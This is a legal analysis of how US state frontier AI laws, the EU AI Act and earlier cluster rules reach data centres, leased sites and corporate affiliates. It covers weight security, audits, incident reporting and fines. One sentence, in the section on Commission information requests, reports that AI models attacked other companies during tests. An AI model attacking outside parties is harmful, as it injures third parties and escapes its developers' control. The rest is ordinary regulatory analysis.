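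All three states require the developer to comply with its own framework, which can give the duty some force at a leased site. Suppose Meta promised in its framework that two authorised people would be present whenever anyone opened a server cabinet holding weights. If a technician opened one alone at Hyperion, Meta would have broken its framework, even though the joint venture owns the building. If Meta had promised nothing about leased sites, a regulator would struggle to find a breach. A developer therefore has some reason to promise less about the sites it controls least, where a promise would be most useful.

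Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but they do not have to say where the model was running. It is also unclear how far "internal" extends within a corporate group. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and the laws define an affiliate but do not say whether one counts as a third party. Suppose a lab lets engineers at a sister company use an unreleased model. If the sister company is a third party, the lab has deployed the model and must publish a transparency report. If it is part of the same internal operation, the public is told nothing and the state receives a confidential summary.

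For incident reporting, theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Someone could copy a model from a data centre and sell it, and the developer would not have to report the theft until the model hurt somebody or another part of the definition applied. The California committee listed the requirement that certain kinds of incident actually cause harm among the changes made to narrow the bill. This is a serious gap for data-centre security, because a report made after someone has been injured comes too late to help recover the weights.

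When an incident qualifies, the reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of their laws requires a landlord or cloud provider to tell the developer anything. If a guard employed by the landlord finds a cabinet that has been forced open on Monday and the developer hears about it on Friday, the 72 hours probably run from Friday. If the guard works for the developer's own subsidiary, a regulator could argue that the developer knew on Monday, but that argument depends on general rules about when one company's knowledge counts as another's.

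The guard could also report to the state herself, since all three laws open their reporting systems to the public. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review hers. SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the committee records that lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. The Illinois bill uses the same definition and forbids retaliation by a frontier developer, but it does not mention retaliation by a separate company that runs the building. The bill leaves Illinois's general whistleblower law in place, which may give the guard some protection. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

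### Can an inspector or an auditor go in?

None of these laws gives an official the power to enter a data centre, whoever owns it. Once an attorney general has sued, the ordinary rules for gathering evidence in civil cases may allow a request for access to the premises. This is a slow way to check physical security, and it requires an alleged violation first.

New York could require developers to disclose more without a new statute. The act lets the responsible office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), make rules to implement it and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency. The office could plausibly require each large developer to list the data centres where it keeps the weights of frontier models and name the company that runs each one. It would have much more difficulty using its reporting powers to justify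 entering those data centres.

So far DFS has done neither. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, the department has launched its registration portal and issued guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. By early December there was no sign of a formal DFS regulation extending any duty to affiliates or data centres. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. Its staff could do much of this without visiting a data centre, but they could not then confirm that the locks match the company's description.

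Illinois's audit requirement may come closer to reaching data centres. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later, the developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records. The act also lets the developer require "on-premise review" as a security measure, which means the auditor may have to read sensitive files on site. That provision gives the auditor no right to inspect a data centre.

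Some auditors will still need to look beyond the developer's own files. If the framework promises physical security at every site that holds weights, an auditor can hardly confirm compliance without door logs, visitor records or camera footage. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including who is responsible for implementation by its employees and "its contractors". Those contractors could include a cloud provider or a company that manages a building.

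Whether the auditor gets these records depends on where their holder sits in relation to the developer:

- If a subsidiary of the developer runs the data centre, the developer can order it to hand over the records, and can let the auditor in if it wishes.
- If the developer's parent or sister company runs it, the developer can only ask. The parent could easily arrange access, but the act places no duty on the parent.
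- If an outside landlord or cloud provider runs it, access depends on the contract. A developer signing a long lease now would be wise to include audit rights that begin in 2028.

An auditor who is refused records can say so in the audit report, which must describe the audit's method and the information reviewed. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. This puts some pressure on a developer whose landlord will not cooperate, though the landlord risks little.

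The independence rule has a related weakness. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but does not mention affiliates. An auditor with a stake in the cloud provider that stores the weights seems eligible, even though it might have to criticise that provider's security. Illinois could have covered stakes in the developer's corporate group by using its existing definition of "affiliate", but an unrelated cloud provider would need separate wording.

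### New York's ownership disclosure

New York's disclosure rules cover a developer's ownership more directly. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's names, principal place of business, every New York office, three contacts and certain owners.

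If the developer or its *ultimate parent* (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or has done so in the past five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only those who own 50% or more of the developer. Beneficial owners are the people or companies that enjoy the benefits of ownership, whatever name is on the share register.

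These rules conflict when a listed company owns most of a private lab. Suppose a listed parent owns 55% of a lab, an investment fund owns 10%, and staff hold the rest in small stakes. The lab is privately held, so the 5% rule seems to require listing both the parent and the fund. But the ultimate parent is publicly traded, so the 50% rule seems to require listing only the parent. The section also refers to "such owner" without first mentioning an owner. DFS can presumably settle this in its registration form, and the fuller list would be more useful.

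The disclosure covers the chain of ownership above the developer, but not the developer's subsidiaries, sister companies, joint ventures or cloud providers. An investment fund that owned 80% of a developer's main data centre would not appear unless it also owned a large enough share of the developer. The required addresses are those of offices, which would not normally include a data centre. An official could therefore learn from the statement who is behind the developer without learning where its models are.

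A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The last condition is unusual because it concerns the model rather than the company. A lab that transferred its model to a sister company would have to file again even if no shares changed hands. It would not have to file again if it sold the data centre where it trained the model to a joint venture, because neither the model nor the lab would have a new owner. Illinois copies these rules but requires renewal every year.

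The penalty clause is worded more broadly than the duty to file. The office may fine "any person" $1,000 a day for developing, deploying or operating a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure. The clause probably doesn't cover a cloud provider that runs a model for an unregistered developer. The provider could conceivably be a person who "operates" the model, but the clause bases the daily fine on the entity's failure to file "as required", and only the developer has to file. The Paypers reports that the state may also take action against companies that fail to register by 1 January 2027, although a spokesperson would not explain how.

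A data centre in New York can still affect who has to comply. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer with no New York office or customers could fall under the act by running its model on rented chips in Buffalo.

### No federal statute, and several attempts at one

Federal law adds no equivalent duties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation on AI. In June President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Latham & Watkins, set up a government review of new frontier models, but participation is voluntary for developers.

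The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court against a company that signed it, or against a landlord or cloud provider that did not. It is also unlikely to replace the state laws. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard comes from a federal law, regulation or guidance document and includes comparable audits and incident reporting. New York allows a similar substitution only for incident reports.

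The other federal question is whether federal law will override state AI laws (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried other means. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement asserting that federal law overrides some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The White House has also opposed state bills directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, with the same 10^26 threshold and a similar revenue test, that died in the state senate after the administration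 sent a letter opposing it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on outside audits, incident reporting or openness about risks. Most of what the three state laws do falls in these areas, so their future would depend heavily on what counted as "new".

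On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which probably helps her version, although the president could still veto it.

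Even under the original text, a state might have some ability to regulate the data centres themselves, because the pre-emption clause concerns obligations on AI *developers* and the bill expressly preserves laws that apply generally. A security rule for every large data centre, whoever trains models there, would have a good chance of surviving. A rule that made developers answer for their affiliates' data centres would be more likely to be pre-empted, because it would add a duty to the companies the bill is meant to shield.

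## Does the EU AI Act cover the infrastructure behind a model, whoever owns it?

Unlike the American frontier laws, the EU's AI Act expressly mentions the machines behind a model. Article 55(1)(d), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and those with systemic risk are roughly the most capable ones. The duty falls on the *provider*, broadly the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market.

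This wording covers the model's infrastructure whether or not the provider owns it, so a provider that leases a building or rents chips has the same duty as one that owns its data centre. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. It says that protection should cover the model's physical infrastructure "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", and its examples include servers and physical access controls.

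A provider could object that it can't protect a building that someone else runs. The words "adequate" and "if appropriate" probably give it only a little room to argue this, since it chose the building and negotiated the contract before putting any model weights there. The building's owner has no obligations under Article 55, although it may have some under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security.

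The Act does not define "physical infrastructure". The term must include the servers and storage that hold the weights. Since the duty concerns cybersecurity, it presumably also covers other equipment an intruder could use to steal or alter the model, such as network switches and electronic door locks.

### Whose computing counts towards the threshold?

The Act presumes systemic risk once the cumulative computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach that level in about 2.9 days. A provider can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

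The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under them, a provider should generally count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It makes no difference which company paid for the computation or where the chips were. If a sister company generates 100 samples of private training data and the provider uses the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If the provider builds on existing weights, it must include the computation that went into those weights.

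Providers should estimate the total computation before the main training run starts. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. They can base the estimate on chip usage or on the model's design, so a provider that rents chips doesn't necessarily need the owner's records. Under the guidelines, the notification should include the amount of computation and how it was estimated, but it doesn't have to include the chips' location.

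These rules deal with split training better than California's do. In a smaller version of the earlier example, one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and its sister adds 4 × 10^24, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. If the sister acts on the first company's behalf, the guidelines treat both stages as one model, and the first company is over the threshold. If the sister acts independently, it becomes the provider of a new model, because its added computation is more than a third of the original. It must also count the original 8 × 10^24, which puts it over the threshold.

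There is a gap when the second company adds less than a third of the original compute. If the first company used 9 × 10^24 operations and an independent company added 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it would not normally count as a provider under the guidelines, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change was significant. Within a corporate group, it has a better argument that the second company was acting for the first. The guidelines mention control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding who modified a model, so a group would have little basis to object if the Commission considered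 who directed the work.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, leaves a wider gap. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the larger model but count the computation used to generate private training data from it. A group could therefore train a very large model in one company, never sell it in Europe, and have another company sell a distilled version that stays under 10^25 operations. If the smaller model were about as capable as the most advanced ones, the Commission would have to designate it as a model with systemic risk.

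### Which company in a group is the provider?

Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". This is difficult to apply when one group company trains the model, another markets it and a third holds the hardware. The European Commission's guidelines have no example involving sister companies, but their examples for unrelated companies suggest the following:

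| What the companies do | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| The marketing company commissions the model from the training company and sells it under its own name | The marketing company |
| The training company develops the model for itself and first supplies it to the marketing company in the EU | The training company |
| The training company supplies the model outside the EU, and the marketing company builds it into a system sold in the EU | The training company, unless it clearly excluded use in the EU; then the marketing company |
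| The companies develop the model together as a consortium | Usually the coordinator, though the consortium itself may be |

The company that holds the hardware is not the provider in any of these cases. In the guidelines' closest example, a developer that uploads its model to an online repository hosted by another company remains the provider. A data centre that stores weights for someone else has an even weaker connection to the market.

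A corporate group therefore has some choice over which company is responsible. It could have a small marketing subsidiary in Dublin commission the model and sell it under the subsidiary's own name. The subsidiary would then have to protect a data centre in Tennessee that its sister company owns, even if it had no authority over security there. The Commission could still argue that the parent is the real provider, because it had the model developed and the product carries its trademark. That would be sensible, but it depends on evidence about who commissioned the model and whose name is on it.

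Article 2 of the Act covers providers that place models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this July's amendments marked. Article 55 has no territorial limit on infrastructure either. If xAI offers a Grok model with systemic risk in France, it must protect the machines in Memphis that hold the weights.

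The model must reach the European market, however. A developer that trains a model in Texas and supplies it only to Americans is not a provider under the Act, whatever the size of its cluster. Internal use can be enough, because under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

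### What the Code of Practice requires at someone else's data centre

Article 55 does not define adequate protection. The most detailed explanation is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which independent experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

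Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an October news report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of the Code. xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta said the same month that it would not sign the Code, according to PPC Land (2025).

The duty in Article 55 still applies to a company that refuses to sign the Code. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company must show in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out.

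In Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate security for "their models and their physical infrastructure". A signatory could claim that "their" infrastructure means only what it owns. That reading is hard to maintain alongside the Code's fourth appendix, which describes the measures by reference to where the weights are. For weights that the developer has not published, these include:

- a secure internal register of *all* devices and locations that store them
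- alerts if anyone copies them to a device outside the company's management
- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- "confidential computing as appropriate", which uses special hardware to shield the weights from other software, and potentially from the host's administrators, while the model runs
- physical access to data centres for required personnel only, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices

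A model that the public can use but not download still has unpublished weights. The measures therefore apply to commercial models such as Claude and Grok for as long as their weights exist, unless the developer publishes them.

Commitment 6 and the appendix have no separate rules for weights on another company's machines, so a signatory has to obtain these protections by contract. For example, Anthropic has signed the Code and rents capacity at Colossus from SpaceX. If Anthropic keeps weights there, it has to list Colossus on its internal register and make sure that access to the rooms is limited and that they are inspected regularly. It can require SpaceX to do this, or send its own inspectors if the contract allows it. Anthropic remains responsible for meeting the Code's requirements even though SpaceX controls access to the site.

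The appendix also requires background checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably obtain access to the weights or to the systems that control access to them. At a rented site, this could include the landlord's network engineers. A landlord may be reluctant to let a customer vet its staff, particularly if the customer is also a competitor. Where a listed measure does not suit a signatory's "organisational context and digital infrastructure", the Code allows alternatives that achieve the same objective. Strong confidential computing might replace some of the checks, because an engineer with physical access to the servers is less of a threat if they can see only encrypted data.

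The Commission should be able to learn about these substitutions. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must normally send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the signatory's security measures and justify each departure from the list. It need not include the register of locations, but the AI Office could ask for the register and compare the sites in it with the contracts for each one.

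Commitment 6 of the Code does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. However, the exemption could become large, because as open models improve, more commercial models will fall under it while they are still in use. Article 55(1)(d) of the Act contains no such exemption, and the Commission could still ask what protection is adequate.

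Theft of the weights also falls more easily under the EU's incident rules than under the American ones. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this to include serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure, such as the removal of its weights, even if nobody is injured. Signatories to the Code are also asked to tell third parties, who would include a landlord's guards, about any direct reporting channels, but the Code does not oblige the landlord to use them.

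### Can the Commission look inside the data centre?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can request information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, request corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. The corrective measures can include withdrawing a model from the market.

The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests in late August. One set concerned safety and security, including how companies protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks". The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright. Press accounts differ on how many companies received questions about safety. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert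 Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* says OpenAI and Anthropic received them after both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. According to Arab 48, the Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask the provider for documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A request could cover leases, cloud contracts, access logs and inspection reports for a data centre that the provider does not own. But the Commission cannot use Article 91 to demand logs from the cloud company that owns them, even if the provider has no contractual right to them.

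The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, goes further than the AI Act. It lets the Commission require information from other businesses that are reasonably likely to know about a suspected breach, and inspect their premises. If the AI Act had a similar provision for general-purpose models, officials could question the owner of the computing infrastructure without going through the developer that rents it.

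An evaluation under Article 92 can involve the hardware more directly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can request, including the model's weights, its source code and "the infrastructure used for hosting" it. The provider must ensure that technical or other constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy and short summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

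Access to hosting infrastructure probably means a right to log in, not a right to enter a data centre. The implementing regulation is based on Article 92(3) of the Act, which provides for access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools". It cannot create a power that the Act does not contain, and a visit by officials is not a technical tool in any ordinary sense. The regulation also has no rules about entering premises, such as whether officials need a warrant or what they may seal or copy.

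Rented sites complicate even remote access. The European Commission may request every level of access that a model's provider gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation requires it. But when the provider uses a cloud service, its employees may have no access to the software that manages the physical servers, because only the cloud company's staff use it. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. But the cloud company may keep its own logs, and the regulation does not let the Commission order it to stop.

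The provider bears some of the risk if its contract with the infrastructure's owner keeps regulators out. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. A company that signs a ten-year lease in 2027 forbidding regulators' access will have trouble claiming later that the refusal was beyond its control. It would have a much better defence if the landlord had clearly promised to cooperate and then broken that promise.

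A data centre outside the EU raises the same difficulties as well as a problem of sovereignty, because the Commission cannot send officials to enforce European law in Tennessee without American consent. It can still test a model remotely, however, and providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help it measure what a model can do, but would reveal very little about who can enter the building where the original weights are stored.

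The Commission's strongest leverage over a foreign site is access to the European market. In urgent cases it can block a model from that market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. A provider threatened with losing its European customers would have good reason to put pressure on the site's owner. The owner might care much less, unless the provider were one of its largest tenants.

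### Is the fine based on the provider's turnover or the group's?

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum can therefore depend heavily on whether only the provider's turnover counts or that of its whole group. For a subsidiary with €400 million in turnover, 3% is €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million. If the turnover of its whole group counts, and that is €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

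EU competition law would count the group as a whole, because it applies to an *undertaking*, an economic unit that may consist of several companies. A parent and subsidiary form one undertaking if the parent exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary, so that the subsidiary does not decide independently how to act on the market. The EU Court of Justice presumes this influence when the parent owns all or nearly all of the shares. The parent can try to disprove the presumption, but it rarely succeeds. In *Akzo Nobel* (C-97/08 P, 2009), for example, the Court upheld the Commission's decision to hold a Dutch chemicals company liable for its subsidiaries' part in an animal-feed additive cartel.

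By this test, xAI and its wholly owned subsidiary MZX would presumably be one undertaking. It is less clear whether Meta and the Hyperion joint venture would be, since Meta owns only 20%. The Court has accepted that both parents of a 50:50 joint venture can form an undertaking with it, but the Commission would have to prove from the contracts that Meta actually exercises influence over Hyperion. A cloud company and an unrelated customer would be separate undertakings, even if the customer bought most of the company's capacity.

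The Court has carried part of this doctrine into data protection, where fines also depend on turnover. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), a German property company whose subsidiaries owned the flats faced a fine of about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. The Court held that the competition-law meaning of undertaking applies when calculating the maximum fine, but does not determine whether a company can be fined. The authority still has to show that the company responsible for the data broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

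*ILVA* (C-383/23), decided in 2025, shows how the choice can affect a fine. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain in a larger retail group, had kept data on at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, based partly on the group's turnover. The first court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice confirmed that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. It added that the group's real economic capacity is also relevant when setting an effective, proportionate and dissuasive fine.

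There is a good policy case for treating Article 101 the same way. A group can place its models on the market through a company with little revenue, and a fine limited to €15 million would be trivial to a parent that spends billions on chips. It would be odd to consider the whole group when fining a furniture chain for failing to delete old customer records, but not when fining an AI developer whose model weights were stolen. The Commission also has decades of experience in identifying undertakings.

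The text of Article 101 suggests that the fine depends on the provider's own turnover, not its group's. As adopted in 2024, the article allows fines on "providers" of up to 3% of "their" annual worldwide turnover, and Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body, not as an economic unit. Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, sets percentage limits "if the offender is an undertaking". The data-protection regulation also uses the word "undertaking", and its preamble refers expressly to competition law. Article 101 neither uses that word nor refers to competition law. Courts tend to be cautious about reading a heavier penalty into a provision that does not clearly contain it, and a general purpose of deterrence is a weak basis for inferring a difference of €1.485 billion.

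Legislators have referred to corporate groups in another part of the Act. Since this year's amendments, the AI Office has supervised certain AI systems when their maker is in the same group as the provider of the underlying model, according to Mondaq. In the negotiations, Parliament wanted to refer to a "group of undertakings" and the Council to the "same undertaking". This gives both sides a little support, because it shows that legislators consider corporate groups relevant to supervising AI, but also that they know how to mention groups when they want to include them.

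On balance, the provider's own turnover, probably including that of companies it controls, fits the wording of Article 101 better. The European Commission's guidelines refer only to "global annual turnover", without specifying whose. No court has ruled on this. If the Commission wanted a larger fine without relying on the undertaking doctrine, it could try to show that the parent is itself the provider.

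Even if the Court adopted the group measure, *Deutsche Wohnen* suggests that measure would affect only the size of the fine. A sister company that held the chips would still owe no duty under Article 55, and the Commission would have no new right to enter its data centre. Competition law sometimes goes further. In *Sumal* (C-882/19, 2021), the Court held that a cartel victim can in some circumstances sue a subsidiary for its parent's breach, if the subsidiary's business is linked to the subject of the cartel. A data-centre company that stores its parent's models would have an obvious link to a breach of model security. But *Sumal* concerned damages under competition law, and the AI Act would probably need an express rule to make the data-centre company liable in the same way.

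## Has any law regulated the computing cluster or data centre itself?

A legislature could put duties on whoever owns or runs the facility, rather than on the developer as the American and European frontier laws do. This would avoid much of the difficulty with parent companies and affiliates, since a data centre has a fixed location and someone is always in charge of it. But that person may know nothing about the model.

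The clearest example that took effect was a US requirement to report large training clusters, which lasted just under fifteen months. California's legislature passed a bill with wider duties for cluster operators, but the governor vetoed it. Critical infrastructure laws regulate many data centres, but for reasons largely unrelated to what AI models can do.

### The federal order of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models and, separately, from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" (Federal Register, 2023). These holders had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The rule covered companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities", so a special-purpose vehicle that owned such a cluster but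 trained no models would have had to report too.

Until Commerce wrote its own test, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

1. Its machines were all in a single data centre.
2. Network links of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", meaning directly or through other machines in the cluster.
3. Together they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

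Commerce began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024) says that companies had told the department about their safety tests, their training plans and the large clusters they possessed. But Commerce had sent the survey to companies it identified as developing powerful models or planning to, so a company that only held chips for others was unlikely to receive it, even though the order covered such companies.

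### Commerce's proposed rule

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed making the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). A company that was acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months, would email BIS at the end of the quarter. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. BIS could ask for clarification within a further seven days. Once a company had nothing more to report, it would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

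BIS also changed the test for a cluster by dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data centre and raising the link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the figure of 10^20 but specified that it was "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and can double the speed a manufacturer advertises.

The proposal does not mention subsidiaries or affiliates. It applies to each "covered U.S. person", a term that includes any entity organised under American law, together with its foreign branches. This gives different results for different corporate structures:

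- A Delaware subsidiary that buys a large enough cluster must report it, whether or not it trains anything. Nobody has to prove who controls the subsidiary.
- A foreign branch is part of the American company, so its cluster counts. A subsidiary incorporated in Ireland is a separate, foreign company and falls outside the definition. Its American parent might still have to report, if the parent's own work on the cluster amounted to "developing" it.
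- If two sister companies each buy half of a cluster, neither has clearly acquired a cluster above the threshold. The proposal has no rule for adding their halves together, although BIS could have argued that the two were one "organized group of persons", a phrase in its definition of a company.

The drafting suggests that BIS was thinking mainly of developers. The four topics it had to ask about all concern models: training activities, ownership and protection of the weights, safety-test results and other information about reliability. A company that owned chips and rented them out would have had little to say about any of these. The list omits the cluster's location and capacity, which the executive order expressly required, though BIS could ask about other things. BIS expected the thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies.

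The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about the industrial base for national defence, which lets the president inspect a person's "premises or property" as well as demand records. Federal officials could therefore in principle have been allowed to enter the data centre, a power that no state frontier law provides. The proposed rule used only the power to ask for information.

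Some commenters objected to any use of computing thresholds, including Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The objection is stronger against a rule about models, because a small model may turn out to be dangerous. A cluster threshold only has to identify machines that can do very large training runs, and computing power measures that ability almost directly.

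The proposal does not seem to have become a rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order containing the instruction that BIS was carrying out.

### SB 1047 and the cluster operator

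The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), instead set out duties for whoever *operates* a computing cluster. It defines a cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, with the same link speed and computing power as in the executive order, but doesn't require the machines to be in a single data centre. The lawyer Harned pointed out this difference in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* while the bill was pending.

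The operator's duties arise when a customer uses enough computing to train a "covered model", broadly one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator must have written procedures to:

- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose
- assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model
- repeat these checks before each use, if the customer keeps coming back for that much computing
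- record the internet addresses and times at which the customer logs in
- keep records of all this for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request
- shut down promptly, if need be, any resources the customer is using to train or run models

These are mostly know-your-customer duties. They don't require the operator to guard the server hall or protect the weights, which the bill left to the developer. The shutdown capability is the exception, since it would have given someone other than the developer the practical means to stop a training run. This duty became broader as the bill progressed. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a duty to be able to shut down resources used to train a covered model, and the final text adds resources used to operate models. The analysis also states that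 the bill did not create a licensing regime.

The duties apply only to an operator with customers, so an operator that trains only its own models has none. At Colossus II, SpaceX would have had to run these checks on Anthropic, but not on the team training Grok in the same building. For Grok, SpaceX would have had the bill's developer duties instead. The bill does not define "customer", so it is unclear whether a parent is a customer of the subsidiary that runs its data centre. The parent probably is a customer if the subsidiary invoices it, but having a subsidiary check its own parent's identity would achieve very little.

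A rule on computing clusters can fail to cover the owner of a leaseback site such as Hyperion. SB 1047 defines the cluster as the machines, not the building, so Meta would be the cluster's operator and the joint venture that owns the site would have no duties under the bill.

Operators faced small penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A court order to comply would have mattered more than these penalties, since Anthropic, for example, pays SpaceX more than $50,000 in rent every two minutes.

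SB 1047 also had a rule on corporate structure that the later state laws lack. It would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, to the extent that other law allowed, on two conditions. The companies must have taken steps to limit liability purposely and unreasonably when they designed their structure, and the structure must have frustrated the recovery of penalties or other remedies as a result. If a lab had moved all its money to a sister company just before training a risky model, and then could not pay a fine, the sister company would probably have owed it too. But a data-centre venture that exists to attract lenders would rarely meet the first condition, because its owners have an ordinary commercial reason for it. The rule also applied only after a violation, so it would not have given the sister company any duty to look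 after the data centre beforehand.

### How many chips reach 10^20?

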